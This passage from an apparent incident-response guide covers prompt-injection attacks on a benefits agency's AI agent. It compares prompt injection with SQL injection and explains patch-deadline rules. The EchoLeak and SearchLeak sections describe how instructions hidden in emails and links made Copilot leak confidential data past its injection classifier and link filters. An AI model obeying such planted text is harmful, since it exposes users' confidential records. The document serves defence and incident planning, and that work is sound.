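Exercises can show whether authorising containment in advance saves any time, provided that everyone measures from the same moments.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the agent's first harmful action until a person reads the alert |
| Time to contain | From that reading until a refused request confirms that the agent has lost its access |
| Share of test attacks noticed | Test attacks that staff noticed, divided by all those that reached the agent |
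| Unsafe action rate | Test runs in which the agent attempted a forbidden action, divided by all runs |
| Contacts reached | People who answered within 15 minutes, divided by people called |
| Service kept | Applications handled per day during containment, divided by the usual number |

The last measure discourages staff from shutting everything down to get a fast time. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that can't see the extent of an AI incident may suspend far more than it needs to. Its response framework therefore assesses how well people can observe and control a system. If the benefits agency loses the agent completely, caseworkers can still check 250 of the usual 400 applications a day, or 63%. With the reduced agent running, the agency should be able to check more than that.

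Average detection times can mislead because they leave out attacks that nobody notices. Suppose the team carries out ten test attacks. Staff notice seven, after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 40 minutes, and miss three. The median for the seven is 4 minutes. If the team counts the missed attacks as slower than all the others, the median for all ten is 5.5 minutes. The team should report that figure along with the share of attacks noticed (70%) and the worst case.

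Ten attacks are also too few to show a trend. If the agency detects seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 35% to 93%. A rise to nine out of ten the next quarter could easily be luck. The agency can combine results from several quarters or run many more small tests on the copy.

West and Gologorsky recommend tracking accuracy as well as speed. A fast response doesn't contain an attack if the engineer disables the wrong account. In their example, an analyst completes a lab exercise with 50% accuracy in four hours, then a comparable one 24 days later with 75% accuracy in three hours. The second exercise has to be new to the analyst, or the improvement may only reflect memory of the first.

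Each finding should lead to a change in the runbook, with an owner and a date for another test.

| Finding | Change to the runbook | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy's number was two years old | The incident lead calls every contact each quarter | An evening call without warning |
| The helpline logged the caller's letter as a typing error | "Someone else's details" becomes a trigger on page one, with a script | A staged call |
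| The disabled account kept working for 40 minutes on a temporary pass | The engineer also cancels open passes and checks for a refused request | A timed drill on the copy |
| Staff missed three attacks that changed an applicant's income | Software compares the payslip with the agent's note, and caseworkers check any difference | Twenty new pairs of payslips |
| A planted note survived the clean-up | The inventory gains the memory store that everyone had forgotten | A search for the note after a restart |

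Some findings will cost too much to fix soon. For each one, the system owner should sign a dated statement that accepts the risk, names the temporary safeguard and expires after, say, six months. When it expires, the owner has to fix the weakness, narrow the agent's access or sign again with the latest test results attached.

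## How the plan compares with web application security

Most agencies already have security experience to draw on when they plan for attacks on an LLM system. The benefits agency ran a public website for years before it bought an agent, so its security staff know how to find and repair a website's weaknesses, and much of that work carries over to the agent. The main difference is that web developers can rule out some attacks completely, but nobody can yet make a language model immune to hostile text.

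### Conventional practice and its deadlines

Web security starts from lists of known flaw types. OWASP's list includes injection, in which software runs an attacker's input as a command, and broken access control, in which users can open other people's records. Developers review each other's code for such flaws, and scanners search the code or send test requests to the running site. Before a major release, an agency may hire penetration testers, who try to break in and report how they did it. A web application firewall blocks incoming requests that match known attacks.

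When someone finds a flaw in a widely used product, the supplier or another authorised body gives it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Analysts score its severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The supplier publishes a patch, and customers install it.

Organisations often install security patches late. In 2025, they fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median repair took 43 days, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. AI may also shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which requires federal civilian agencies to repair the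 most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them defer others. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the directive as a move from CVSS scores to real-world risk.

Under the directive, the deadline depends on whether untrusted people can reach the affected system over a public network, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attack's effect is total or partial. The effect is total if the attack gives total control of the software or discloses everything on the system. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each combination.

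| System and attack | Not in catalogue, partial effect | Not in catalogue, total effect | In catalogue, partial effect | In catalogue, total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not public, not automatable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not public, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic check |
| Public, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic check |
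| Public, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days, with forensic check |

In the forensic check, staff look for signs that someone has already broken in. Agencies must follow these deadlines from 7 December 2026. According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the federal government, suppliers of those services face matching rules from the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

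At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies already have some practice with short deadlines. In late October, CISA gave them only days to patch critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, because attackers were already exploiting the flaws (Federal News Network, *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs*, 2026).

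### SQL injection and prompt injection

Most software uses the language SQL to query databases. Suppose the agency's website lets applicants check a claim by typing its number, and a careless developer has made the page paste the applicant's input straight into an SQL command. An attacker types a number, then a character that ends the value, then a condition that is true of every claim. The database receives a single string of text, interprets all of it as a valid command and returns every claim.

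The doctored lease works in a similar way, because the model also receives the agency's instructions and the attacker's sentence as a single string.

Web developers can prevent the SQL attack with a parameterised query. The software sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the claim whose number is ?", and separately supplies the visitor's text as a value that can only fill the gap. If the text contains the attacker's condition, the database looks for a claim with that text as its number and finds none. The protection works for every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

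Current models have no equivalent to the parameterised queries that protect web applications from SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns web security specialists that treating the two attacks alike can lead them to rely on the wrong defences. Its author, David C, is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research.

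David C argues that a database handles commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour instructions, label the data or try to detect attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the model lacks. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated defences of all these kinds, which supports the argument.

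David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary program that attackers trick into misusing its authority, but they can only make an LLM harder to trick and limit the harm. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be unsuitable for the job. David C also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. It took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare.

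### Designs that limit what untrusted text can trigger

The NCSC article's argument concerns the model. The surrounding software can still provide guarantees about an agent that reads hostile text. David C recommends such safeguards and points to design work by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich.

A strict design for the benefits agency would set the agent's steps before any model reads the lease. When a caseworker asks the agent to check claim 1047, ordinary software sets the plan: open that claim, extract the rent, dates and landlord's name from the lease, compare them with the application form and draft a letter. A model with no access to tools reads the lease and fills in those fields. The software accepts the rent only if it is a number, and it takes the claim number from the caseworker's screen, never from a model.

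A sentence hidden in the lease then can't make the agent open claim 2210, because the lease's contents can't affect which file the software opens. If the software has no ordinary bugs, this protection is as reliable as a parameterised query. David C is probably right that no one can fully prevent prompt injection in current models, but an agency can still rule out particular harmful actions.

The hidden sentence could still make the model report a rent of $900 when the visible lease says $600, and the caseworker would notice only if she compared the report with the lease. The landlord's name is free text, so it could contain an instruction to the model that drafts the letter. The agent also becomes less useful, because if the lease mentions an earlier claim that matters to the case, the agent can't look it up until the caseworker asks.

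David C also recommends a simpler rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading an applicant's lease, the benefits agent could open only what the applicant may see, which would have stopped the theft of 60 files. The rule is harder to apply to a case file that also contains letters from an employer, a landlord and a doctor, because the agent could then open only what all of them may see, which might be nothing. The agency would have to make exceptions and test each one.

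Parameterised queries don't control access to records. A visitor who types another claimant's valid claim number into a search page that uses them can still see that claim unless the software checks who is asking. Web developers therefore already know how to build the checks that an AI agent needs most.

### What carries over

The table compares an ordinary web application with an LLM system at each stage of finding and repairing a weakness.

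| | Web application | LLM system | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A defect in code or settings | Hostile text, a model that follows it and access that makes it harmful | Needs adapting |
| Reproducibility | The same request usually has the same effect | The same text may work only sometimes | Needs adapting |
| Fix | A patch removes the defect | Changes make an attack less likely or less harmful | A complete fix for the model has no counterpart |
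| Proof of the fix | New code and a failed replay | Many failed attacks, then a watch period | Needs adapting |
| Severity scoring | A CVSS score for the product | A rating that depends on the agent's access | Needs adapting |
| Filtering | A firewall blocks known attacks | A classifier flags suspicious text | Role unchanged, but needs new tools |
| Identity | Separate accounts with least privilege | The same, plus a record of who wrote the text | Unchanged, with one addition |
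| Logs | Requests, logins and errors | Also prompts, outputs and tool calls | Needs adapting |
| Recovery | Clean software, data and passwords | Also memory and the retrieval index | Unchanged for servers; needs adapting for the new stores |

A developer can usually trace an SQL injection to one line of code. Microsoft argues in a post about its own incident response that harmful AI behaviour can arise from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved text and the user's request, so investigators may narrow down the causes without finding a single defect. At least one cause of the lease attack, an account that could open every file, was a flaw that a web tester would have recognised immediately. Handlers should look for flaws like this first because they can fix them.

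*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) advises investigators to reconstruct events mainly from logs, because the same attack text may work only sometimes. Web testers already use repeated replays to find another intermittent problem, race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two processes happen to run in a certain order.

No patch removes prompt injection from a model. Meghnagi and colleagues list stricter instructions, new filters, narrower access, further training and a newer model version as possible remedies, but warn that each can change the model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. For example, a new instruction not to disclose other people's records might stop the benefits agent from naming an applicant's partner in a joint claim. Microsoft makes repairs in three stages. Staff block known attacks and restrict access within an hour,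 extend those measures to related attacks over the next 24 hours, and then take as long as they need to fix the source.

An engineer can confirm that an SQL injection is fixed by reading the new query and replaying the attack once. An agent has to withstand many attacks before it restarts. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* also adds a watch period after each stage of the repair, with written criteria for ending it. The benefits agency might end the last watch period after four weeks without an unexplained search. The agency can still confirm an access rule with a single refused request.

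A product's CVSS base score is the same for every customer, but the harm from a prompt injection depends on what each customer has connected. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a severity rating method from OWASP's response guide for generative AI. It rates five kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and uses the highest rating, not an average, as the overall severity.

In both fields, filters stop crude attacks and give staff time to make a lasting repair. Microsoft calls block lists "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", and David C is wary of them too. An ordinary web firewall won't help much against the doctored payslip because it looks like any other upload. The agency needs a filter for the extracted text and, as Meghnagi and colleagues advise, another for the model's output.

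The rules for accounts are nearly the same as in web application security. Microsoft (2026) asks investigators to establish which agents an organisation runs, how staff have configured them, what data they may access and whether they used that access as expected. The agency also needs to know who wrote the text that the agent read. On an ordinary website, a request usually comes from the person logged in, but an agent in a caseworker's session may be following instructions that an applicant wrote.

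Ordinary web logs omit most of what investigators need from an agent, but web teams have a good method for connecting records, called distributed tracing. It gives each request an identifier that follows it through every program involved. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend tracing agents with frameworks such as OpenTelemetry, which an agency may already use for its website. Microsoft adds signals that web teams may not watch, including changes in a classifier's confidence scores and unexpected behaviour after a model update.

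Engineers rebuild servers, replace passwords and restore databases much as they would after any break-in. But a web team that follows its usual recovery checklist could easily miss the agent's memory and the retrieval index.

### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a CVE number

In one well-documented case, a supplier handled a prompt injection much like any other software flaw. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses an attack that Aim Security demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files.

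The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it may retrieve that email along with confidential documents. Copilot then puts some of the confidential data into a web address in its answer, and the employee's computer contacts that address without the employee clicking anything. The attack got past a classifier meant to detect prompt injections, a filter for outside links, and a rule that let the page contact only approved services. The last safeguard failed because an approved Microsoft service passed the request on.

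Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June, the same day Aim Security described the attack. Customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, and according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. So private reporting, a shared CVE number and a fix before publication all worked, though the fix took about four months.

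The Copilot flaw's vulnerability number was less useful to customers than one for software on their own computers would have been. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) names no affected version. Customers' scanners therefore had nothing to detect, and customers had to take Microsoft's word that the fix worked.

EchoLeak also received different severity scores, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US national vulnerability database. The scores differ mainly because only Microsoft treated the harm as spreading beyond the flawed component. Whether harm spreads this way is hard to judge for an assistant whose purpose is to connect email with other files.

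BOD 26-04 came a year later, but its deadlines raise a similar difficulty. CISA recorded that attackers could automate EchoLeak, that its effect was total and that nobody was known to have exploited it. Given those findings, the deadline would be 3 days if Copilot counts as publicly exposed and 60 if it doesn't. It's unclear which applies, because only employees can ask Copilot questions but anyone on the internet can send them an email for Copilot to read. FedRAMP asks cloud suppliers whether a flaw is likely to be reachable over the internet, which is a better question for indirect prompt injection.

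In June 2026, after that repair, the security company Varonis disclosed another such attack on Copilot, called SearchLeak, which combined a prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that a link to a genuine Microsoft site carried instructions to Copilot. Because of a race condition, the employee's browser acted on part of Copilot's answer before a safeguard had made it harmless, and Microsoft's search engine then passed the data to the attacker. Microsoft again assigned the vulnerability a number and repaired its servers, and found no evidence of malicious use.

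Both attacks sent data out through a service that Microsoft's own rules allowed. Ordinary web security work on those services could have blocked the theft, even though the model followed the attacker's instructions. Customers can also reduce the possible harm by configuring Copilot to ignore outside emails, as Aim Security notes, or by limiting the content that Copilot indexes, as Varonis recommends.

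The benefits agency can't expect a CVE number for its search account, because the excessive access is a setting at one agency, not a product flaw. Nobody outside the agency will score it or set a deadline, but staff can answer the directive's questions themselves. Hostile text can reach the agent from the internet, an attacker can automate uploads, and a successful attack could disclose every case file. These answers lead to a three-day deadline, even with no entry in CISA's catalogue.

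CERT/CC classes an effect as partial if the attacker has only "an importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control", and a partial effect would give the agency 14 days instead of three. The agency should judge that opportunity over a realistic number of attempts. An attacker can automate 200 uploads, so the agency should keep the three-day deadline even for an injection that works once in 200 attempts, which staff might otherwise class as partial.

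If the supplier controls the setting, the agency also needs the supplier's cooperation. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a legal alert, explains that the directive doesn't apply to contractors but that agencies must review their contracts with those who support or run their systems. That review is a good time to add deadlines for weaknesses that have no CVE number.

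### Does an agency need a new playbook?

Microsoft's incident responders argue that AI "breaks" the method of replaying a failure, finding the defect and patching it. Meghnagi and colleagues, Deloitte Italy consultants writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, similarly say that older response plans make three assumptions that fail for AI: systems behave the same way each time, suppliers can patch weaknesses, and evidence is in familiar places such as system logs and disk images.

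Microsoft says that clear ownership, containment before investigation, early escalation without blame and honest communication carry over unchanged. Meghnagi and colleagues want organisations to extend their existing programmes in stages rather than start again. NIST hasn't settled how far its guide should change. In May, Nelson asked what guidance would suit the guide's current readers when only the attacker uses AI.

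Other specialists put more weight on established controls. In September 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quoted several who think known security and policy measures can largely control the dangers of AI. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, recommends that companies monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. He accepts that these controls somewhat reduce capability and speed but calls this "a familiar cybersecurity challenge".

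Those specialists were discussing AI companies' agents that had broken into outside systems, and the fear that AI could take over the internet. They weren't asked whether an agency needs a new playbook for prompt injection, so their views are only indirect evidence on that question. Hartman's proposals also require changes to ordinary practice, since an agency can't monitor an agent with web server logs alone.

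The evidence that assumptions from web application security fail is strongest for investigation and repair. Tests by CAISI and by Nasr and colleagues support this, and SearchLeak shows that a supplier can fix one attack route and still face another attack of the same kind. But Microsoft and Meghnagi's team don't measure whether people with an extended playbook respond better, and Microsoft and Deloitte sell security services.

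Containment is the best argument for established controls, because disabling an account stops a misled agent as well as a human thief. Reddy and Gujral also match the steps of EchoLeak with entries in OWASP's list for ordinary web applications and with existing NIST controls, including least privilege and limits on information flow. But the right category is easier to find after an attack than before it, so the match doesn't prove that a conventional review would have caught EchoLeak.

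An agency should therefore extend its existing playbook and keep one response team. If the teams were separate, the AI team might miss SearchLeak's race condition and the web team might miss its prompt injection. With a single playbook, the night engineer also doesn't have to classify an attack before looking up what to do.

Meghnagi and colleagues spread the extension over 90 days. In the first 30 days, an organisation lists its AI systems, adds AI attacks to its incident categories, checks its logs and works out which reporting laws apply. By day 60, it has a containment playbook for each system and has decided who does what. By day 90, it has run at least one exercise and stops any release that fails its attack tests. The benefits agency shouldn't wait until the second month to limit its search account, since it has worked out that the repair is due in three days under BOD 26-04.
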